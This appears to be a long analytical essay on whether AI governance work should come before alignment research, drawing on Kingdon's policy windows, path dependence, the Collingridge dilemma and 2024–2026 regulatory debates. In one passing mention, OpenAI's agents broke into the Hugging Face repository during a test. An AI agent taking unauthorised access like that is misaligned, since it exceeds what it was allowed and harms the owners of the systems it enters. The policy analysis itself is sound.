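# Policy windows and the case for putting AI governance before technical research

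## What the argument says and the ideas it rests on

Most people who work on reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) work on either alignment research or AI governance. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, such as looking for training methods that stop a model from deceiving its users. AI governance covers the laws, agencies, standards, treaties and company commitments that determine who may build and use AI systems, and on what conditions. A governance specialist might draft a licensing bill or advise a ministry on what developers should have to report.

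Money and skilled people are scarce in both AI governance and technical research, so a foundation with one more year of grants to give, or a researcher who could work in either field, has to choose between them. Some people argue that governance should come first because political openings for new rules are short and the rules governments adopt early tend to stay, while the technical problems will still be there to work on afterwards. The argument draws on John Kingdon's account of how proposals reach a government's agenda, the theory of path dependence in economics and political science, and David Collingridge's dilemma about the control of technology, all of which are older than the current debate about AI.

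### How political openings arise and close

Governments face more problems than they have time for, so Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, asks why some problems reach the agenda and others don't, and why governments never act on some that do. Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave the best-known answer in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He doubted that officials usually notice a problem, study the options and then pick the best one. In the multiple streams framework, which grew out of his book, three kinds of activity run side by side and more or less independently.

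*Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) describes three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a matter for government because an indicator worsens, an existing programme fails, or a sudden, visible event such as a disaster draws public and official attention (a "focusing event"). In the policy stream, specialists propose, criticise and recombine solutions, often with no current problem in mind. An idea is more likely to survive if it is technically feasible, affordable, consistent with the specialists' values and likely to win a majority. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want, and what politicians take the public mood to be.

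A policy window is a limited period in which someone can join Kingdon's three streams of problems, policies and politics, so that a proposal that was politically impossible becomes possible. Kingdon called the people who join them policy entrepreneurs. They put time and money into one idea and wait for a problem to attach it to.

Suppose a parent has spent three years asking the town council for a pedestrian crossing outside a school. She has a drawing and a contractor's price. The council has no objection but hasn't acted. Then, six weeks before a local election, a car hits a child on that road. The councillors now see the road as a problem and have a reason to deal with it, and hers is the only plan available. They vote for it at the next meeting. If she had started drawing on the day of the accident, the council might have just put up a warning sign.

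In this framework, a problem or a change in politics can open a window, but the policy stream cannot. The parent could have improved her drawing for another ten years without bringing the vote any closer. Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave, which Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* takes to mean that entrepreneurs' surroundings matter more than what they do.

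Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, summarizing Kingdon, says that windows close when the problem seems fixed, the crisis has passed, a key person leaves, people generally feel that nothing will come of the effort, or no single proposal emerges. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch. Solutions may therefore have to exist beforehand. In their account, most windows for major change close before anyone has used them.

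Kingdon's framework explains how a proposal gets onto the agenda, but a proposal on the agenda is still some way from becoming law. Herweg and colleagues describe a later extension with a separate "decision window", in which a politician has to assemble a majority through concessions and package deals, and plenty of proposals presumably fail at that stage. Scholars also use the framework's terms loosely. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cite the core texts, only 334 of which applied the framework. They repeat an earlier review's complaint that its users share a vocabulary but not definitions. This is a problem for the word "window", because if an analyst recognises a window only because a policy passed, the claim that policies pass through windows cannot be proved wrong. The framework also partly assumes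 that windows are brief, so evidence is needed to show how long attention lasts in practice. Zahariadis, in *Agenda-setting and Multiple Streams*, relaxes that assumption by asking whether policy can change while a window stays open continuously.

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government curated between 2016 and 2020. He found a striking amount of attention to ethics but few specific policies. He tentatively suggests that the reasons include a lack of technically feasible solutions and a clash with prevailing economic goals. If he is right about feasibility, usable proposals were scarcer than attention, partly for technical reasons. This complicates the case for putting governance first. For example, a rule that developers must show a model to be safe needs some accepted way of showing it.

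### Why early choices last

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make later departures from them harder. Many writers use the phrase for the much weaker claim that history matters. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) restricted it to processes with increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes the next step along it more attractive relative to the alternatives.

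He illustrates the idea with an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the share of red, and so the chance of drawing red again, rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Once the urn holds 100 balls, a further draw moves the share by less than one percentage point. Every run settles on a stable mixture, but nobody can predict which. The early draws, which are largely luck, influence it by far the most.

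Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled a similar process in a market where each technology improves as more people adopt it. Small chance events could commit the whole economy to one technology, even a less efficient one, and ordinary taxes and subsidies could not easily reverse the result. This state is called lock-in, and people now apply the term to rules and institutions as well. An early rule is locked in when it is very hard to change even if many people would now choose differently.

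In later work Arthur traced increasing returns to four conditions, and the school crossing illustrates all of them. The council has already paid for the lights and kerbs and would have to pay again to build elsewhere (set-up costs). Drivers and children get used to the crossing and handle it better each year (learning). The school moves its gate and the bus company its stop, and each move makes the crossing more useful to everyone else (coordination). A shopkeeper rents the premises opposite because she expects the crossing to stay, and her shop becomes another reason to keep it there (expectations). If an engineer finds five years later that a spot two hundred metres away would be safer, moving the crossing will be far harder than it would have been at the start.

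The economist Douglass North argued that institutions have all four properties, and Pierson thought politics was even more prone to lock-in than markets. A badly designed agency seldom has a competitor, whereas a badly run firm loses customers to better ones. Politicians who change course face the drawbacks now, while the benefits may arrive under somebody else. For that reason, in 1981 Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, declined to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term finances, calling them "some other guy's problem". Legislators also deliberately make laws hard to repeal because they expect their rivals to hold office eventually. People who hold authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour, so that a small early advantage grows.

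The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that avoidable lock-in is rare, because investors profit from backing whatever will be better in the long run. Pierson replied that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for it. This is a good reply where laws are concerned, but it shows only that correction is weak, not how often early laws need correcting. Pierson also accepted that change continues within bounds until something wears away the forces that keep the path in place. A government can sometimes move everybody at once, as Britain's did with the metric system, where the cost of switching was fairly low. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, observed that the label had spread to almost any process in which someone can claim to find increasing returns, which is a reason to ask what would hold a particular AI law in place.

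The theory is also neutral about quality. The mechanisms that protect a good early rule protect a bad one equally well.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. In its best-known passage, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argues that society can still control a technology early in its life, but too little is known then about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

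Collingridge's example was the car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, changing how people designed and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could have foreseen the problems with leaded petrol or air pollution. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic life, and those same steps make it hard to change.

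The case for putting governance first relies on one half of Collingridge's dilemma, that technologies become harder to control over time. The other half, that their effects are hard to predict early on, is a reason not to write detailed rules early. Collingridge himself recommended decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone easily, rather than acting early on a best guess. He also wanted society to keep several options open.

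Croy objected that flexibility costs money, and that without some ability to forecast, nobody can tell how much of it to buy. He also thought the dilemma too stark, because prediction comes in degrees. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to foresee than those of the car in 1908. For AI, this means judging rule by rule whether we can foresee enough, since different rules need different amounts of foresight. A duty to report serious incidents needs rather little, far less than a technical standard for safe training methods.

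### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the case for governance first runs as follows.

1. Political openings for significant AI rules are brief.
2. When an opening comes, the proposals that pass are the ones that people prepared beforehand.
3. The rules and institutions that governments choose early last a long time.
4. Delay makes governance harder, because the AI industry gains political power and because the relevant capabilities spread to more actors.
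5. Alignment research loses little by waiting.

Therefore governance work should come first.

This is a conclusion about order, so it depends on a comparison. Let G be the value of a year's governance work done now and G′ the value of the same work done a year later, and let A and A′ be the same two quantities for alignment research. Doing governance first yields G + A′. Doing alignment research first yields A + G′. Governance should go first if

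G − G′ > A − A′,

that is, if governance loses more by waiting than alignment research does. Premises 1 to 4 all concern the left-hand side, and only premise 5 concerns the right. The conclusion cannot do without some claim of that kind. Someone who accepted the first four premises completely would still have no reason to put governance first if a year's delay did even more damage to alignment research. Strictly, premise 5 asks for more than necessary: the research could lose a fair amount by waiting, so long as governance loses more.

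Two separate lines of reasoning could show that governance loses by waiting. The first uses premises 1 and 2: an opening comes and closes while nobody has a draft. The openings must be rare as well as brief, because missing one that recurs every year delays governance by only a year. The next one must also be close enough that this year's work affects it. Premise 3 makes missing a window worse, especially if somebody else did have a draft, since theirs will be the rule that lasts. The second line of reasoning uses premise 4, which would hold even if windows were common, because the industry would be stronger and there would be more actors to regulate each time one opened. The argument can therefore still hold if either premise 4 is sound or premises 1 and 2 both are.

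Premise 3 depends on an assumption missing from the list, that the early rules will be good enough to be worth keeping. Without that assumption, durability is a reason for caution. People who would delay binding rules accept that early choices last, and they cite option value, the benefit of keeping a decision open until more is known. Premises 1 and 2 support drafting proposals now but have little bearing on whether a legislature should enact them now, so a person could accept both and favour preparing today and committing later.

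### Urgency and importance

The comparison above depends on how much each field loses by delay, which is different from how much it matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of alignment research is worth 100 units now and 95 next year, while a year of governance work is worth 40 now and 10 next year. Doing governance first gives a total of 40 + 95 = 135 units, while doing alignment first gives 100 + 10 = 110. Governance should therefore go first in this example, even though alignment research is worth more than twice as much.

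Advocates of governance first therefore claim too much if they say that governance is the more important field, or that it should receive most of the money over a decade, because their premises don't establish either. The distinction between importance and urgency also answers a common objection, that an unaligned system would be a disaster under any set of laws. That may be true, and it bears on how much alignment research matters, but it doesn't show that the research cannot wait a year.

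The calculation assumes that somebody will do the second task. If a donor has one grant to give and nobody else will fund what she leaves out, she is choosing between 40 and 100, and should choose by importance alone. The same is true if advanced AI arrives before the second year's work can start. The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of work are independent. If the rules worth passing depend on tests that alignment researchers haven't invented yet, postponing the research also lowers the value of the governance work, so 40 is too high.

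## The case for putting governance first because openings close

### A deadline of eighteen months

In October 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *The case for targeted regulation*, which urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months because the time for preventing risks in advance was "closing fast". A month earlier Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

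Anthropic's first argument was that the technology was advancing quickly. The best score it cited on a test of real software-engineering problems rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 49% a year later. On the hardest part of a graduate-level science test, models' scores rose from 38.8% to 77.3% in under a year, compared with 81.2% for human experts. The company had warned in 2023 that models might pose real risks in hacking and weapons of mass destruction within two to three years. It now thought those risks were substantially closer.

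The rest of the case was political. A government that delayed might end up with "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that held back useful AI and still failed to prevent the dangers. Under Kingdon's framework, this could happen if a disaster made the problem urgent and legislators passed whatever draft was available, even one written in a week.

Anthropic asked for fairly little. It wanted developers to publish their safety policies and test results, with some way of checking that these were accurate. It also wanted incentives for good policies and rules simple enough to follow. It preferred a federal law but doubted that Congress would act fast enough, so it proposed state laws as a backstop.

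By the time the eighteen months ended in April 2026, most of the new rules had come from the backstop, state legislation. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists three transparency laws that the company helped to pass: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which it dates to 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, which it dates to early 2026. The federal government had fewer binding rules than at the start. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) records that President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, with its reporting requirements, in January 2025. Congress had not replaced it with a law on the most capable models, and still hadn't in December 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills "on the table". The European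 Union had a binding AI Act, but it dated from August 2024, before Anthropic's post.

American governments did part of what Anthropic asked. The states passed narrow disclosure rules that the company supported, and the hasty, badly designed law it feared had not appeared.

### From keeping options open to binding rules

Amodei's essay explains why safety advocates had asked for so little. In 2023 and 2024 most policymakers saw AI as one more consumer technology, so few would have backed strict rules. The advocates also didn't know what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have failed to address them.

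Here Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma and illustrates it with Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments that ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. He writes that if the company sets rigid requirements in advance, it will very likely spend 95% of its compliance effort (presumably a figure of speech) on requirements that turn out to matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. Rewriting a statute is much harder than rewriting a company policy.

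Anthropic and others therefore pressed for measures that would "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, controls on chip exports and the collection of data on jobs. By June 2026 Amodei thought these measures were no longer enough. He had concluded from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, that AI could now disrupt banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, and he expected biological risks to follow. He wants an equivalent of the US Federal Aviation Administration for AI. A qualified third party would test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out the details, including a duty to report serious incidents within fifteen days and a yearly review of which developers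 the law covers.

Amodei calls the moment a "unique window of opportunity" because people can see the risks, have felt some of the economic disruption, and have reacted with a public backlash that has made policymakers unusually willing to act. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the politics had come together, and Anthropic released its legislative proposal alongside the essay to supply a solution.

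By Amodei's own account, though, waiting had some advantages, because a binding law would have been harder to pass in 2024 than in 2026 and probably worse. His essay is good evidence for starting governance work early, since he wanted the transparency laws partly to supply evidence for later rules, but much weaker evidence for enacting strict rules early.

Some measures would need an early start even if Congress were equally willing to legislate every year. Anthropic's framework also asks governments to invest in surveillance systems, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure, which take years to build and "cannot be stood up in a crisis".

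### An imperfect first step

OpenAI had long resisted binding rules, but it changed its position on 9 September 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI repository Hugging Face during a test. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called on Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned. Lehane borrowed an idea from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had described a "defenders window", a limited time in which the organisations that protect critical systems can use the best AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. Lehane thought policymakers also had a limited time to set up lasting safeguards before AI outgrew the institutions meant to govern it.

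Kingdon's window closes when attention moves on or a key politician leaves, whereas Brockman's closes when capabilities spread, whether or not anyone in government is paying attention. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes something similar, which it calls a "governance window", a period in which large developers are far ahead of the models anyone can train cheaply, so rules can target a few companies. One kind of window can be open while the other is shut. A week after Lehane's statement, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that the chance of a law before the November elections had essentially gone, although AI had hardly spread any further in those seven days.

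Lehane also said that OpenAI would support serious bills even if it would have written them differently, because "the greater risk now is waiting too long" to take a first step. The company endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to back.

His preference for an imperfect law is in tension with the premise that early rules last, because the imperfections would last too. Lehane answers that governments should strengthen the framework as the technology changes, and Anthropic's yearly review has a similar purpose. But the easier a law is to revise, the less anyone gains by being the first to write it. Advocates can avoid this problem by making a claim that is narrower than "act now" and, I think, better. They can argue that the parts worth having early, such as an agency with trained staff and a legal right to information, are durable, while the technical requirements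 can change.

### Why delay might cost more than haste

Kolt and colleagues give a more general reason to act early. They treat AI as a complex system, one with many interacting parts, in which a small failure can spread and grow. They argue that in such a system the harms of delay often multiply, whereas the downsides of acting early often only add up. They compare this to closing a border in a pandemic, which works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. By the time officials have full information, the closure may achieve very little, so the case for strong intervention can weaken as the evidence improves.

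Suppose a harm starts at 1 unit and doubles every month until somebody intervenes, while a precaution costs 2 units a month. Taking the precaution six months early costs 12 units, but waiting six months lets the harm grow to 64. If the harm instead doubles once a year, it grows to only about 1.4 units in six months, and the precaution still costs 12. The harm then takes about seven and a half years to overtake the precaution's total cost, which is plenty of time to learn more. The argument therefore depends on how fast the harm grows, and on whether it grows exponentially at all.

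Kolt and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to risks likely to spread quickly and exponentially. They say much depends on how closely an AI system is connected to others. A faulty model that runs a power grid might qualify, but a biased hiring tool used by one firm probably wouldn't.

The other half of the comparison is also open to doubt. Their example of an early measure is extra guardrails after worrying interim test results, which a regulator could presumably lift later. A rule that keeps new companies out of a market for ten years is different because the harm it does can compound too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the common argument that preparing too little for advanced AI is worse than preparing too much, but adds that the downsides of excessive precaution are easy to underrate because they are diffuse and delayed. The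 early investments it lists are testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring, which would be useful even if advanced AI came decades later. The asymmetry is convincing for spending of that kind, but it doesn't automatically apply to a ban or a licence.

### The argument outside the companies

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, gives the fullest version of the timing argument from outside industry in *The Closing Window* (2026). He asks whether governments that later want to restrain AI development will still be able to. He lists fifteen developments that could prevent them from doing so and rates how easily each could be reversed. He rates five as "almost impossible" to reverse, including continued progress in training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

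Much of Barnett's reasoning rests on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors could find, but running it takes only a few. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy of a model is gone, so once a dangerous one exists, governments would have to watch far more machines. By contrast, he rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible.

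Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep chip production concentrated, improve monitoring and begin talks with rival powers, all at what he considers relatively small cost. He doesn't ask them to halt development now. He argues for urgency on the basis of option value, which is also the main argument for delaying binding rules. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because both aim to keep choices open. Those who favor delay fear that a law will close off choices, while Barnett fears that the technology will do so if there is no law.

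*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* is closer to Kingdon's view. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote it in December 2026, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. He calls the next two years a "crucial window" but expects the president to veto the strongest measures. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he thinks will probably require another warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to alarm people but not so serious that they can no longer respond. Willingness to act might then be 10 or 100 times greater, and he wants people to draft the legislation now, while they have time to get it right.

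*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a paper on African AI policy, warns that governments which postpone work on longer-term risks may have fewer options later, because infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse and other countries are already writing the rules. Acting early gives these governments a chance to influence rules that will affect them anyway. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told WPXI in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* that oversight also gets harder as models grow more powerful, because it becomes harder to understand why they act as they do.

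### What the companies stand to gain

The rules Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for would apply to them as well as their competitors. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House think such rules would protect the companies' dominance and raise costs for smaller rivals. The companies' support is also selective. OpenAI backed the independent audits in a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, but did not endorse the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

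The details of the proposals answer part of this criticism. Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers that train models using more than a set amount of computation and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up would be exempt, but a challenger big enough to threaten the leaders might not be, and it would have to build a compliance department, which the leaders already have.

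A company's motives matter when outsiders have to take its word about timing, though they don't make its claim false. In 2024 Anthropic supported its deadline partly by citing continued progress on "as-yet undisclosed systems" inside AI companies, which no legislator could check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that oil and tobacco companies misrepresented important data while policy windows were open. It does not accuse AI developers of doing the same, but it concludes that governments should have third parties verify what companies tell them.

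The outside advocates add some independent support, since they want things the companies might well dislike. Barnett wants governments to be able to stop AI development altogether, and Wiblin wants them to slow it down. But they aren't fully independent of the companies. Barnett's evidence that companies are racing to automate AI research includes Anthropic's own account of AI-assisted research, and Wiblin points out that the companies are "begging" for more time.

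Industry influence is a more specific problem for acting early. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner's remark that the "greatest latitude of choice" exists when a technology is first introduced. It also examines how industry uses its informational advantage over lawmakers to shape their understanding of AI. If both points are right, legislators depend heavily on the companies for information during the period when rules are easiest to shape. That is a reason to fund independent expertise before an opening comes, and building that expertise is itself governance work.

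### A deadline that keeps moving

Advocates have now warned several times that the window is closing. Anthropic's eighteen-month deadline passed in April 2026. In June Amodei described an exceptional opportunity, and in September Lehane wanted a law before Congress adjourned in December. By December Wiblin was writing about the next two years. A legislator who has heard all this could reasonably conclude that there will be another chance, and may pay less attention to the next warning.

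The forecast about cyber risk has done better than the political one. In 2023 Anthropic expected real cyber risks within two to three years, and according to its chief executive they had arrived by mid-2026, though this is the company's assessment of its own forecast. Policymakers were more willing to act after the eighteen months than before them, the opposite of what one would expect if the opening had been closing since 2024.

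Barnett would reply that no one can see the point of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before somebody trains it, so governments may learn only afterwards that they have passed it. He is probably right that no one can name the date. But a warning without a date is hard to test, because no missed deadline could count against it, and people could have made the same warning just as confidently ten years ago.

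Advocates would do better to say how much governments lose in a year. Researchers can measure this for some items on Barnett's list by counting the chips outside large data centres, or by estimating how much less computation a given capability needs each year. His sources' estimates of that yearly reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the low end of that range and about 28 at the high end.

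## The case for delaying binding rules and building capacity meanwhile

Governments should weigh what they lose by waiting a year to regulate AI against what they could learn in that time. Legislators who regulate AI early know little about it, and their rules may stay in force after they know more. Some critics conclude that governments should delay binding rules until the dangers are clearer. Others also favor delay but want governments to use the time to hire experts, collect information and acquire powers they may need later.

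### Waiting until the dangers are clearer

Dean Ball, one of the most prominent advocates of waiting, takes advanced AI seriously. He was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and he told Wiblin in September 2025 that some form of superintelligence was 80 to 90% likely within twenty years. He objects to early regulation because it "invites path dependency". His example is open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter them. Such models might stop a few AI companies from becoming too powerful, and a safety law that made them hard to publish would then help bring about one of the outcomes Ball most fears. They might also be a terrible idea, and he thinks nobody, himself included, knows yet. Nobody knows how future models will go on learning after release either. If they do it by updating their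 own parameters, they will need different rules from models that take in more text at a time.

Others would wait for more general reasons. According to chandsooran's summary in *Cochrane's Law*, the economist John Cochrane holds that governments should not regulate AI until they have experience of its effects and costs. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer favours "permissionless innovation", which *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes as limiting government to enforcing existing laws and helping industry regulate itself. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) asks where a given risk arises, and whether a proposed law targets that point or just applies to AI in general.

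Ball set out his reasoning in most detail in 2024, while California was considering SB 1047. *The Timing of AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, lists what a person must believe to think that waiting for evidence means waiting too long. Models must leap from doing little harm to being able to cause catastrophes, which he defined, following the bill, as something like $500 million in damage. Those models must also be out of control, because somebody publishes them, their owners control them badly, or a malicious group builds its own. And policymakers must stay indifferent for the six to eighteen months in which all this happens. Ball found the leap believable and the rest unlikely. He expected developers to monitor how customers used their models, and he recalled how quickly the federal government took control of daily life during the pandemic.

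A person has to believe all of this at once. If someone gives the leap, the loss of control and the indifference an even chance each, the chance of waiting too long would be one in eight if the three were independent, but they aren't, because a sudden leap leaves developers and governments less time to prepare. The argument also doesn't depend on indifference, since legislators can be thoroughly alarmed and still pass nothing, as Congress had shown by December 2026. The monitoring that Ball relied on covers what customers do with a model, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own.

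He was right that officials would react. In 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI with a 30-day review period. Hashim writes in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that Ball was "fairly confident" it was a mistake.

Ball's position has changed with the evidence. He opposed SB 1047 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after the new "reasoning" models had impressed him. In February 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he still opposed binding safety standards because he doubted that officials could write any that improved on what the companies already did. But he wanted outside experts to check the companies' claims. He argued that a safety plan published because the law requires it, like Walmart's published accounts, would mean little if nobody audited it. He expected the time for such checks to come within a year or two, and he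 preferred private bodies under federal oversight to government inspectors. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports, so he now has a stake in the rules.

### What a year's wait is worth

An invented example shows how large option value can be and what destroys it. Suppose a proposed rule gains 10 if an AI risk turns out to be grave, and costs 4 if it turns out to be slight, because companies and their customers then bear the burden for nothing. The probability that the risk is grave is 0.4. Passing the rule now is worth

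0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6.

Now suppose that the legislature can wait a year and will then know how serious the risk is. If the risk is grave it passes the rule, though the year without protection has used up 2 of the 10. If the risk is slight it does nothing. Waiting is worth

0.4 × 8 = 3.2,

or twice as much. On average the legislature gives up 0.8 in lost protection and saves 2.4 in avoided mistakes.

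This assumes that the legislature will still be able to pass the rule. If p is the probability that it can, waiting is worth 3.2p, which is less than 1.6 if p is below one half. People who think political openings are rare will give p a low value, while Ball would give it a high one because he expects alarming evidence to make legislators more eager to act. They could therefore disagree about when to act even if they agreed about how dangerous AI is.

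The calculation also assumes that the year of waiting produces an answer. If it doesn't, the legislature faces the same odds with a smaller possible benefit, and passing the rule is worth only 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.8. If the opening is sure to last, waiting is better than acting now only when the chance of getting an answer is above one in three. That condition is hard to meet for AI, because a year without a disaster is some evidence about the models people used that year but much weaker evidence about the models developers will release the next.

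### Repeal and expiry dates

The loss from a mistake is 4 in this example because the rule stays in force. If the legislature could repeal it as soon as the risk proved slight, the loss might be only 1, and acting now would be worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4.

| Policy | Result if the risk is grave (0.4) | Result if the risk is slight (0.6) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a permanent rule now | +10 | −4 | 1.6 |
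| Wait a year, opening sure to last | +8 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Pass a rule now, repeal certain if mistaken | +10 | −1 | 3.4 |

If early rules are easy to repeal, acting now is therefore better than waiting, even when the policy window is certain to stay open. Much of the case for delay depends on early rules being hard to undo.

In the United States, mistaken rules usually stay in place. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 of the bills Congress passed in 2023 became law, and a legislature that passes so few laws will seldom repeal one. If r is the probability that the legislature repeals a mistaken rule, acting now is worth 1.6 + 1.8r. If the policy window is sure to stay open, r has to be almost 90% before acting now is worth more than waiting.

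A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, makes inaction work the other way. A legislature that does nothing gets rid of a bad rule, but it also loses a good one. Suppose the rule lapses after a year and the legislature renews a good one with probability q. If the risk is grave, the rule delivers 2 in its first year and the other 8 only if it survives. If the risk is slight, it costs 1 and lapses. Its value is

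0.4 × (2 + 8q) − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 + 3.2q.

Waiting is worth 3.2p. If renewing the rule is as hard as passing it a year later would have been, the sunset clause is worth only 0.2 more than waiting. If renewal is easier, the advantage is larger. Renewal may well be easier, because an agency already enforces the rule, companies have already paid to comply with it, and the expiry date puts the subject on the agenda. But opponents also know the date, and they only have to prevent one vote.

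How long a law runs matters as much as whether it expires. In 2025 Congress considered preempting state AI laws through a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them. It would have expired after ten years, or five in the final version, but Winter and Bullock object that it would still have closed off options, since states could have done little about anything that happened in the meantime. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A sunset clause corrects errors only if the law expires soon after the evidence is likely to arrive, which for AI probably means two or three years. The yearly review in Anthropic's proposal is a weaker safeguard, because the law continues if the reviewers do nothing.

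### Learning from use and learning from time

In the example, the legislature learns just by waiting a year. Gans (2024) examined proposals to delay the adoption of AI until people understand its harms, and found that whether to delay depends on how regulators learn. If they learn from real-world use, delay postpones the knowledge as well as the harm, so faster adoption is generally better, especially if people can stop using the technology when it goes wrong.

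*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale back down. The further the technology spreads, the more society gains if it is good or loses if it is bad, and at first nobody is sure which it is. Scaling up produces evidence, and so does time, because some side effects take years to appear however many people use the product. A firm that learns by scaling up may spread something harmful that nobody can withdraw, while one that waits postpones the benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it collects an outsized share of any gains.

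Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm privately knows and however keen it is to gamble. The regulator caps how much the firm may scale up in each period and uses the latest evidence to set each new cap. For example, it might let a company offer a medical chatbot to 100,000 patients this year, then decide next year's cap after seeing what happened to them. Each cap matches what the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself with the information it has. The firm cannot go faster, and if a firm that is keen to gamble still chooses to go slower, society benefits.

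The other theorem shows that if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, then among policies with the same guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it. It therefore works without a law that binds the regulator to it. This weakens the idea that early rules are valuable because they are hard to change, at least for rules about how fast a technology may spread.

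Koh and Sanguanmoo's model does not support waiting before regulating, because the regulator needs the power to set a cap, and a supply of evidence, from the first period. Ball also uses option value, but worries that a rule will be permanent, whereas in the model the technology is permanent and the regulator can adjust the rule freely. Neither argument clearly settles what a government should do if the rule and the technology are both hard to reverse, so it has to judge which it could reverse more easily. The model also has only one firm and no rival country, so it leaves out the possibility that a competitor gains ground while the firm slows down.

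### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) want governments to gather evidence and acquire legal powers without yet imposing strict rules. LawAI's announcement, *Radical Optionality* (2026), describes their strategy as "avoiding overregulation while rapidly building the institutions, information channels and legal authorities" that governments may need. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the same passage in *Import AI 456* (2026) and presents the strategy as a third way between regulating and not regulating.

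They make four assumptions. Transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could arrive within ten years. Nobody can say with confidence what it will be like. A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight. And governments take years to build the capacity for that oversight. They disagree with Ball's 2024 article on the last assumption. A government may be able to spend trillions within weeks, but it can't assemble a team of people who know how to test AI models for dangerous abilities that quickly.

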